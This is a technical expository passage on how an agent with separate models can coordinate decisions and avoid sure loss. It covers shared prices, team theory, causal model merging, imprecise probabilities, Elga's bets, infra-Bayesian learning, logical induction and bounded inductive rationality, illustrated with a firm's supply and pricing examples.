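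The price settles only if the coordinator adjusts it in small enough steps. If the coordinator changes the price by $1 for each hour of excess demand, it approaches $24 steadily from any nearby starting point. If the coordinator changes it by more than $4.80 for each hour, the price overshoots $24 by a growing amount.

Such a price always exists if the problem is *convex*, which here means that the tasks can divide the resource as finely as they like and that each extra hour in a task is worth no more than the one before. Otherwise, there may be no suitable price. Suppose one project needs 6 hours and is worth $150, another needs 10 hours and is worth $200, and neither is worth anything if unfinished. With 10 hours available, the firm should choose the second. But the first is worth $25 an hour and the second only $20, so whenever the price is low enough for the second project to be worth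 doing, the first is too, and together they need 16 hours. The coordinator will raise the price until only the first project remains, and the firm will earn $150 instead of $200.

Prices can also coordinate decisions about risk. In the earlier fuel example, a cautious agent twice took a sure $40 instead of two opposite bets that together always paid $100. The agent could avoid this by treating a dollar received if the fuel price rises and a dollar received if it doesn't as two resources, each priced at 50 cents. Each bet would then be worth $50, so the agent would take both. These prices only work if both tasks are modeled with the same two possibilities, so the tasks need a small model in common.

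### When each part does its best

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied groups whose members share one goal but have different information. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), they look for the best set of decision rules, one for each member, and distinguish it from a set that no member could improve alone.

Each part of an agent can make the best choice given what the other parts do, while the agent as a whole does worse than it could. Suppose two parts each choose *a* or *b*, and the agent receives 1 if both choose *a*, 2 if both choose *b*, and 0 otherwise. If both are choosing *a*, either part would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0 by switching alone. The agent gets half of what it could, and improving one model at a time will never fix this, because both parts have to switch together.

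One credible announcement would solve the problem by leading both parts to switch to *b*, since each should choose *b* if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above one third. Marschak and Radner's approach can also be used to calculate what a message is worth. Suppose the better action varies from week to week, with equal chances, and only the purchasing department knows which it is. Matching on the better action earns the firm 2, matching on the other earns 1, and failing to match earns 0. Without a message, the departments can do no better than both choose the same action every week, which earns 1.5 on average. With a message they earn 2 every week, so the firm should be willing to pay up to 0.5 a week for it.

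Radner showed in 1962 that, under some technical conditions, the problem cannot arise if the payoff is a smooth and concave function of all the members' actions together. Concavity again means diminishing returns, here to any combined change in the actions. Without smoothness, the problem can still arise. For example, if a firm has three trucks and three drivers, and each delivery needs one of each, neither the vehicle department nor the staff department gains by adding one more on its own. The firm may therefore stay at three deliveries even if a fourth would be profitable.

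### Agreement about what is possible

Separate models can describe the same thing without having any variables in common. In *Local Models Semantics, or Contextual Reasoning = Locality + Compatibility* (2001), Chiara Ghidini and Fausto Giunchiglia represent each context by a set of possible situations, described in that context's own terms. A *compatibility relation* specifies which situations in different contexts can occur together.

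In one example, two people look at a box from different sides. The box has six sections in two rows of three, and each may contain a ball. Neither person can judge depth, so one sees only two positions and the other only three. "Left" means something different to each of them, but if one sees a ball, the other must see one too. This rule excludes 10 of the 32 combinations of views, and neither person has to know the layout of the box to use it.

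The models exchange only facts of this kind, such as "there is at least one ball", so coordination takes little work and is possible even when they use different vocabularies. But a compatibility relation does not contain probabilities. None of the firm's three tables has a zero entry, so all eight combinations of the three variables are possible. The models would therefore be fully compatible in this sense, but the firm would still lose at least 70 cents.

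### Merging causal models

Models can also predict the same frequencies of events but assign them different causes. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) examines when causal models with overlapping variables can come from one larger causal model. Each model has rules that compute each variable from its direct causes and a random factor, so it can answer *counterfactual* questions about what would have happened if a cause had been different.

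A version of their worked example involves a firm that uses two carriers. One model covers the choice of carrier and late deliveries, and half of all deliveries are late with either carrier. This could mean that the carrier never makes a difference, or that every late delivery would have been on time with the other carrier and every on-time delivery late. The firm's records fit both explanations, and so would the results of any experiment that only varied the carrier. The answer matters if the firm wants to claim compensation for a particular delivery.

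A second model covers port congestion and late deliveries. The port is congested 60% of the time, and deliveries are late only when it is congested. If the firm chooses carriers regardless of congestion, the two models together rule out the second explanation. When the port is clear, 40% of the time, deliveries are on time with either carrier. The remaining constraints imply that at most one late delivery in five would have been on time with the other carrier. The firm can work out this limit without collecting any records that include both the carrier and the state of the port.

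In 1,000 random examples of this type, each with two independent yes-or-no causes, merging narrowed the range of possible causal models at least 30% of the time, occasionally by more than half. Merging can lower the upper limit on a cause's influence, but Gresele and colleagues prove that it can never rule out the model in which that influence is smallest.

This method requires exchanging much more than messages about shared variables, because one procedure has to process all the models together. The computation also grows quickly, since two yes-or-no causes allow 16 possible rules for the effect and five allow more than four billion. A firm can avoid the problem by making sure that each variable appears in at least one model with all its direct causes. If no hidden factor influences more than one variable, such models provide the same information as observing all the variables together.

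*Merging joint distributions via causal model classes with low VC dimension* (2018) suggests that causal models may merge in only one way even when many joint distributions fit the probabilities. For instance, the purchasing and pricing models alone did not determine the probability that the fuel price and the rival's price move in opposite directions. That probability has to be 0.18 if the fuel price affects the rival's price only through demand and nothing else connects the two prices.

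Later work removes some of the restrictions on what the models must share. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) studies how to predict the effects of actions from experiments that each covered only some of the variables. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) covers models that describe a shared variable at different levels of detail, such as sales in units in one model and only as high or low in another.

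### At what point the parts become one model

An agent has a *distributed global model* if its separate models and the rules for exchanging information together determine a probability for every combination of its variables. An agent that passes messages on a junction tree has one. For example, the firm can compute the probability that the fuel price and the rival's price will both go up, even though neither of its two tables contains it. The chance that fuel goes up is 0.5. If it does, the pricing model, after one message, gives the rival's price a 0.82 chance of going up too, so the probability of both is 0.41.

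The two tables alone allow any answer from 0.4 to 0.5. The firm gets a single number only because message passing, like the division formula, assumes that the two prices are unrelated once demand is known. An engineer who chooses this method gives the agent a global world model, intentionally or not. The engineer should check the assumption about the prices against records that include both.

Separate models keep their practical advantages. The firm can replace its pricing model without changing the purchasing model, as long as the new model is consistent with the purchasing model on demand. If the connections between models form loops, the firm gets a distributed global model only if it merges the models.

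A price for a driver's time falls well short of this standard. It makes the tasks act as if they were maximising one total, but it does not provide any probabilities. Prices for money in different circumstances come closer. The coordinator could set a price for a dollar payable in each of the eight possible combinations of fuel price, demand and rival's price. If the eight prices added up to one dollar, they would have the form of a joint distribution, and every task that bet at those prices would be protected from a Dutch book. The coordinator's price list would then be the table of eight numbers that the firm originally did without.

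## Deciding when no model covers the whole world

Message passing and shared prices help only if someone can specify how the models connect, and often nobody can. The firm may have no records that cover all its variables at once, or it may face a rival whose behaviour fits none of its models. An agent in this position can still get guarantees, though weaker ones than a correct joint distribution would give.

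### Bounds instead of probabilities

Like the donor who was clueless about the effects of bed nets, an agent can reason with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the name and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets. Walley's agent states the highest price at which it will buy each bet and the lowest at which it will sell. De Finetti required these two prices to be equal, but Walley allows a gap between them, within which the agent need not trade.

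Let *f*<sub>i</sub>(ω) be what bet *i* pays in case ω, and *p*<sub>i</sub> the agent's highest buying price. The agent *avoids sure loss* if, for every finite set of bets and all non-negative stakes λ<sub>i</sub>,

the maximum over cases ω of Σ λ<sub>i</sub>(*f*<sub>i</sub>(ω) − *p*<sub>i</sub>) is at least 0.

In other words, no combination of bets bought at the agent's own prices loses money in every case. Selling a bet counts as buying its negative, so the condition covers both buying and selling prices. With finitely many cases, the condition holds exactly when at least one probability distribution satisfies all the bounds. The credal set contains every such distribution.

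The firm's three models failed this test when each assigned a probability of 0.9 to its pair of variables moving in opposite directions. If each model instead gave a range from 0.6 to 0.95, the firm would pay up to $0.60 for a $1 bet on each pair, or $1.80 in total. At most two of the three bets can pay out, so the firm could get back $2 and would avoid sure loss. If the lower bounds were 0.7, it would pay $2.10 and be certain to lose money.

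Bounds on some claims imply bounds on others, and Walley calls the implied bounds the *natural extension* of the original ones. The firm will pay 60 cents each for a bet on the first pair and a bet on the second. Buying both bets can be compared with selling a bet on the third pair for 80 cents.

| Pairs that move in opposite directions | Buying the first two bets | Selling the third bet |
|---|---|---|
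| First and second | gain $0.80 | gain $0.80 |
| First and third, or second and third | lose $0.20 | lose $0.20 |
| None | lose $1.20 | gain $0.80 |

The sale never does worse than the purchases, which the firm already accepts, so the firm should be willing to sell at 80 cents. The upper bound for the third pair therefore falls from 0.95 to 0.8 without any new evidence. In general, the natural extension bounds a new bet's expected payoff by the lowest and highest values in the credal set. The range from 0 to 0.2 that the purchasing and pricing models left for the two prices is an example.

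The linear program that finds these bounds can become as large as the one for exact probabilities. The bounds can also be too wide to settle a decision, so the agent needs a further rule. A common one is to choose the option whose lowest expected value over the credal set is highest. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies this worst-case rule to a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either colour less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red explains this if they value money linearly, since their prices for red and black would have to add up to $100 for each urn. If the probability of red in the second urn can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case rule values both of its bets at $40.

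### Two bets that together cannot lose

An agent that turns down bets because its probabilities are imprecise can miss a guaranteed gain. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets on a claim H, offered one right after the other to an agent whose probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
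|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | $5 | $5 |

Each bet has a negative expected value under some distribution, so the worst-case rule rejects each one on its own. But refusing both gives up a guaranteed $5. An agent with a single probability never refuses both, because Bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%. The blog post *Combining Bets* (2008) uses the same pair to show that an agent can be permitted to refuse each bet without being permitted to refuse both. Elga also assumes that the agent knows about both bets in advance, cares only about money, and has no reason to change its opinion between them. He concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have precise probabilities.

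Some defenders of imprecise probabilities accept that an agent may refuse both bets. Levi held that an agent need not use the same distribution for every decision. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would refuse both sides of a bet at some odds, and replied that cowards may be rational. Refusing both bets is hard to accept here, because the agent knows about the free $5 before it makes either choice.

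Elga considers several rules that would make the agent take at least one bet:

- *Use the midpoint.* The agent bets as if the probability were 45%. It then takes both bets, but it must also value a $100 bet on H at exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence too vague to fix a probability should not fix a price either.
- *Narrow the range.* Refusing Bet A reduces the range to 60–80%, so the agent takes Bet B. But choosing to wear a raincoat would then make an agent more confident of rain, although the choice is no evidence about the weather.
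- *Make a plan, or judge the whole sequence.* An agent that refuses Bet A must take Bet B, without changing its opinion about H. Elga replies that Bet B has the same consequences whether or not someone offered Bet A earlier, so an agent that cares only about consequences has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

A worse problem with the midpoint rule is that it can lead an agent to accept a certain loss. If an agent knows nothing about which of three suppliers will be cheapest, each supplier's probability ranges from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. The agent would therefore pay $0.50 for a bet on each supplier that returns $1 if that supplier is cheapest, spending $1.50 in total to get back $1.

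Elga's objection to plans depends on the principle that past offers are irrelevant to a present choice. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established his principle of sequential choice, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences conflicts with the same principle because it requires an agent to remember the options it gave up.

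An agent that looks ahead and applies the worst-case rule to its total winnings doesn't need to reject the principle. If it has accepted Bet A, adding Bet B replaces a worst expected value of −$5 with a certain $5, so it would accept Bet B. If it has refused Bet A, it would refuse Bet B and get nothing. It can work this out at the start, so it accepts both bets. Elga is right that the worst-case rule lets an agent refuse both bets if it evaluates each one separately.

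To get the $5, Elga's agent has to know that Bet B is coming and include both bets in one calculation. An agent with a separate task model for each bet can do neither. In the earlier results on dominated choices, risk neutrality was enough to make separate decisions safe, but those results assumed known probabilities. Elga's agent is risk-neutral and still misses the $5 when it decides on each bet separately.

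### Hypotheses about part of the world

The worst-case rule needs a credal set, and an agent usually has to learn which one is right. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents learning about an environment too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as an extension of imprecise probability. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete hypotheses, each assigning a probability to every possible course of events, and shifts its confidence towards those that predict best. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* discusses the case where the true environment is missing from the list.

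Suppose a firm's deliveries come from a warehouse in even weeks, when 90% arrive on time. In odd weeks they come through a port, and nobody can predict whether they will be late. Each week the firm can rely on the delivery, which earns 1 if it arrives on time and 0 otherwise, or hire a backup carrier and earn a certain 0.6. A Bayesian learner has two hypotheses. The first puts the probability of on-time delivery at 0.9 in even weeks and 0.99 in odd weeks. The second puts it at 0.5 every week.

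If half of the port deliveries are late, the first hypothesis makes very bad predictions in odd weeks. Each pair of weeks typically multiplies its odds by about 0.29, so after 20 weeks they have fallen from even to about 1 in 260,000. The learner then believes that warehouse deliveries are late half the time and hires the backup every week, because its only hypothesis that was right about the warehouse was badly wrong about the port.

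An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the warehouse without specifying how the port behaves. It gives on-time delivery a probability of 0.9 in even weeks and allows any probability in odd weeks, including one that depends on the firm's past actions. Relying on the delivery is worth 0.9 in even weeks and 0 in odd weeks in the worst case. The firm therefore relies on the warehouse, hires the backup for the port, and earns an average of 1.5 per pair of weeks, compared with 1.2 for the Bayesian learner.

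Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define a hypothesis *M* as a rule that assigns to each action *a* a closed convex set *M*(*a*) of distributions over what the agent might observe. In each round, nature may choose any distribution in the set. The value of an action is its worst-case expected reward,

*f*<sup>M</sup>(*a*) = the minimum over μ in *M*(*a*) of E<sub>μ</sub>[*r*],

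where *r* is the reward. An agent that knew *M* could choose the action with the highest value and expect at least that much in each round. The *regret* of a learning algorithm over *T* rounds is *T* times this highest value, minus the total reward the algorithm can expect in the worst environment that *M* allows.

This standard is modest. If every port delivery arrived on time, the firm could earn 1.9 per pair of weeks, but an agent that earned 1.5 would have no regret relative to the hypothesis that leaves the port's behavior unspecified. Much work on learning against an adversary uses a stricter standard, which compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a result that, in some environments with several steps per episode, regret by that standard grows exponentially with the number of steps.

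Several hypotheses can be true at once, which makes the modest standard more demanding. Suppose the agent's list also included the hypothesis that port deliveries arrive at least 90% of the time. If this were true, low regret would require the agent to average close to 1.8. An algorithm with low regret for every hypothesis on its list must therefore take advantage of a benign environment to the extent that a true hypothesis on the list describes it.

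### What the regret bounds guarantee

Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves bounds for problems in which each hypothesis places linear constraints on the probabilities of outcomes. In one class of examples, each outcome is a sequence, and a hypothesis fixes the probabilities for some steps and leaves the others unrestricted, as in the delivery example. In another example, an algorithm sets traffic lights in a town where residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips. They can divide these trips between the beach and the cinema differently each day, even in response to the lights.

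Appel and Kosoy improved the bound for this setting and proved another for episodic reinforcement learning. The following table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and some factors that depend on the shape of the problem.

| Setting | Earlier bound on regret | Bound from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear constraints, hypotheses with *Z* dimensions | *Z*²√*T* | *Z*√*T* |
| Episodes of *H* steps with *S* states and *A* actions | *H*²(*SA*)<sup>1/3</sup>*T*<sup>2/3</sup> | *H*√(*S*³*AT*) |

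All four bounds grow more slowly than *T*, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. In the second setting, with everything else fixed, a thousandfold increase in the number of episodes divides the earlier bound on average regret by 10 and the new one by about 32. The earlier researchers did not limit total reward in the same way, which accounts for one factor of *H*. The new bound also grows faster with the number of states. By the formulas in the table, with 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the new bound becomes smaller than the earlier one only after about 500 million episodes.

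The algorithm has to forecast what will happen after each action. For a finite list of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy obtain these forecasts from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against any forecast outside the hypothesis's range. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts keep contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor tends to grow richer, but no bettor can own more than the total wealth, which limits the total error. With 1,000 hypotheses and 99% confidence, the sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and a true hypothesis is at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

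Another bettor wagers that rewards will be lower than the forecast. Suppose a true hypothesis requires only that an action return at least 0.7, and the action always returns 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 would be consistent with the hypothesis but would overstate the reward, so this bettor would profit until the forecast fell.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret proportional to √*T*. Kosoy also notes that hypotheses which only place an inequality on the expected reward are often hard to learn. And the bounds give no guarantee if every hypothesis on the list is false, even about the part of the world it describes.

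### Keeping to a plan after learning something

An agent that uses the worst-case rule can reverse its plans when it learns something, even if it foresaw exactly what it might learn. Suppose a firm knows that the fuel price will rise with probability 1/3 and will otherwise fall or stay the same, but has no idea how the remaining 2/3 divides between those two cases. The firm holds a contract that pays $90 if the price stays the same. Next week it will learn whether the price is going to change. If the price is going to change, the firm will choose between a bet that pays $90 on a rise and one that pays $90 on a fall.

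Today the firm prefers the bet on a fall. Combined with the contract, that bet pays $90 unless the price rises, which is worth $60 under every distribution. If the firm bet on a rise instead, the total could be worth as little as $30.

Now suppose the firm learns that the price will change, and updates each distribution in the usual way, by removing the excluded case and rescaling the rest. The probability of a rise is then between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of a fall is between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, the bet on a rise is worth $30 and the bet on a fall is worth nothing, so the firm switches to the bet on a rise. If that bet was the default, an outsider could charge the firm $10 today for changing it and $10 next week for changing it back. The firm loses $10 if the price stays the same and $20 if it changes.

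Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by recording what the agent could have expected in the cases it has now ruled out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies this as a difference from ordinary credal sets: each element of an infra-Bayesian belief has an *offset* as well as a probabilistic part. Let *q* be the probability that the price stays the same, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. After learning that the price will change, the firm keeps the original probabilities of a rise (1/3) and a fall (2/3 − *q*) without rescaling them, and adds an offset of 90*q* for the contract. The two bets then have these values:

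- *fall:* 90(2/3 − *q*) + 90*q* = 60;
- *rise:* 90 × 1/3 + 90*q* = 30 + 90*q*, which is 30 in the worst case.

These are the same totals as before, so the firm keeps to its plan. The rule works in general because it always takes the worst case over the whole plan, including the branches that did not happen. Rescaling the totals afterwards would not change their order.

The agent has to know what it would have received in those branches. If it uses the hedging model to manage the contract and the purchasing model to choose the bet, the purchasing model needs the offset from the hedging model. Without that offset, the agent would switch.

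### Markets that nobody can beat forever

An agent can also be uncertain about claims that its evidence already settles, because it lacks the time to work out the answers. For example, it may have a program but not know what the program will print. A coherent agent would have to give every provable claim a probability of 1 as soon as someone stated it, which no agent with limited computing power can do. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and co-authors, proposes a weaker test.

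Each day, the agent publishes prices at which traders can buy and sell bets that pay $1 if a given claim is true. A separate process gradually proves claims. A trader *exploits* the agent if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains have no limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of true and false to the claims that is consistent with what the process has proved so far. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a trader as efficiently computable if its computation for day *n* takes time polynomial in *n*.

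For example, suppose a new program appears every day, and each will print an even number, but proving this takes months. If the agent always prices "this program will print an even number" at 60 cents, a trader can buy one bet, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy another. The trader never risks more than 60 cents, but its profits grow without limit, so the agent is not a logical inductor. To be one, the agent must learn the pattern and raise its prices long before the proofs arrive. The same argument applies to any pattern that an efficient trader could use.

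The test permits any finite loss. *Logical Induction* proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore price both a claim and its negation at 90 cents for the first 1,000 days and lose $800 to a trader who sold it one contract on each every day.

A stricter test with a fixed deadline would be hard to meet, because there are infinitely many efficient traders, each of which might know a different pattern, and an agent can consider only finitely many of them by any given day. The theory therefore guarantees only that the agent will learn each pattern eventually. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

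### Choices that keep their promises

Logical induction concerns beliefs. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* here is any procedure that recommends an option and promises a reward for each decision. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

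- *No overestimation.* The average of its estimates minus its rewards must have a limit of zero or less as the number of decisions grows.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent must follow its recommendation in some set of test rounds, and the total of rewards minus promises in those rounds must fall without limit.

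An agent can easily satisfy either condition alone. It can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or ensure that no hypothesis gives a higher estimate by always estimating 1.

In the main example, the agent chooses in each round *t* between a known amount *x*<sub>t</sub> and the binary digit of π in position 2<sup>*t*</sup>, which pays 0 or 1. These digits soon become too hard to compute, and nobody knows how to predict them better than chance. The agent should therefore take the digit if *x*<sub>t</sub> is below 0.5 and the known amount if it is above. Oesterheld and colleagues derive this in steps:

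1. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly *x*<sub>t</sub>. It always keeps its promise, so the agent can't build up evidence against it, and its own estimate must be at least *x*<sub>t</sub> in all but finitely many rounds.
2. Another always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. In tests it earns 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must also approach or exceed 0.5.
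3. The agent may not overestimate on average, so it must earn at least the larger of 0.5 and *x*<sub>t</sub> on average. If it cannot predict the digits, it can do this only by choosing correctly in almost every round.

For example, if *x*<sub>t</sub> alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent must eventually average 0.55. It would average 0.45 if it always took the known amount and 0.5 if it always took the digit.

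Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that overestimates its rewards loses wealth until it can't bid enough to win. Every hypothesis also receives a small regular allowance, so that one with a bad record can eventually bid again.

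The allowance determines how long the early losses can last. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the allowances it has paid out, so the allowances must become small. But a good hypothesis that starts with nothing may need its allowance before it can win for the first time. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest paying hypothesis *i* an allowance of 1/(*ni*²) in round *n*. The table compares this with a more generous rule that also meets their requirements.

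| Allowance | Rounds before hypothesis 5 can bid 0.5 without having won | Limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(*ni*²) | about 150,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/(√*n* *i*²) | about 50 | 0.10 |

Under the first rule, the wait for hypothesis 10 would be about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. Both rules give the same guarantees in the limit, so an engineer would have to choose on other grounds, such as how many decisions the agent will make.

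The construction takes little computation compared with the infra-Bayesian algorithm. If every hypothesis runs within a given time limit, the agent's running time exceeds that limit only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Suppose also that each decision includes an option that guarantees at least a certain reward, and that the agent can efficiently identify both the option and that reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average of these guaranteed rewards. They interpret this as protection from Dutch books in the limit.

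### Protection from losses and from missed gains

The approaches differ on the firm's three bets at 90 cents, which together lose at least 70 cents a week, and on Elga's two bets.

| Approach | Three bets at 90 cents | Elga's bets, each considered alone |
|---|---|---|
| Walley's condition | The prices fail the test before any bet | Permits refusing both |
| Infra-Bayesian hypotheses | No hypothesis can contain all three prices | Refuses both if the range stays wide |
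| Logical induction | The prices must eventually change | Eventually gives H and its negation prices that add up to about $1, which favour at least one bet |
| Bounded inductive rationality | The firm must eventually stop losing money on average | Learns to accept both if such claims are true at random half the time |

Only the first two approaches rule out the three prices from the start, and only if someone considers all three models together. A logical inductor could keep paying 90 cents for any finite time, but not forever, because the trader that sells it all three bets makes a guaranteed profit every week. An agent that satisfies bounded inductive rationality can always refuse the bets and lose nothing, so its average loss must approach zero, but it may never have coherent probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could give such an agent the coherence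 properties of a logical inductor.

The tests based on results do better with Elga's bets. If the agent is offered many such pairs, and the claims are true at random half the time, each bet earns $2.50 on average. If a hypothesis recommends accepting and predicts slightly less than that, the bets will earn at least the predicted amount on average, so the agent must learn to accept. An agent that applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately will keep refusing as long as its probability range stays at 10–80%. To accept, it needs a narrower hypothesis that it can learn is true.

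The auction suits an agent with separate task models, because each model can bid for decisions without sharing any variables with the others. The models compete on the rewards they produce, so nobody has to check whether they are consistent with each other. But the reward has to measure what the firm cares about. In the cycle of supply contracts, each model judged a trade by the one feature it covered. If the reward for a trade were the improvement in that feature minus the fee, all three models would produce the rewards they promised while the firm paid $750 per round. Oesterheld and colleagues also design their agent to maximise the reward from the present decision, regardless of the effect on later ones. To protect the firm, each reward would therefore have to include the trade's effect on the value of the whole contract.
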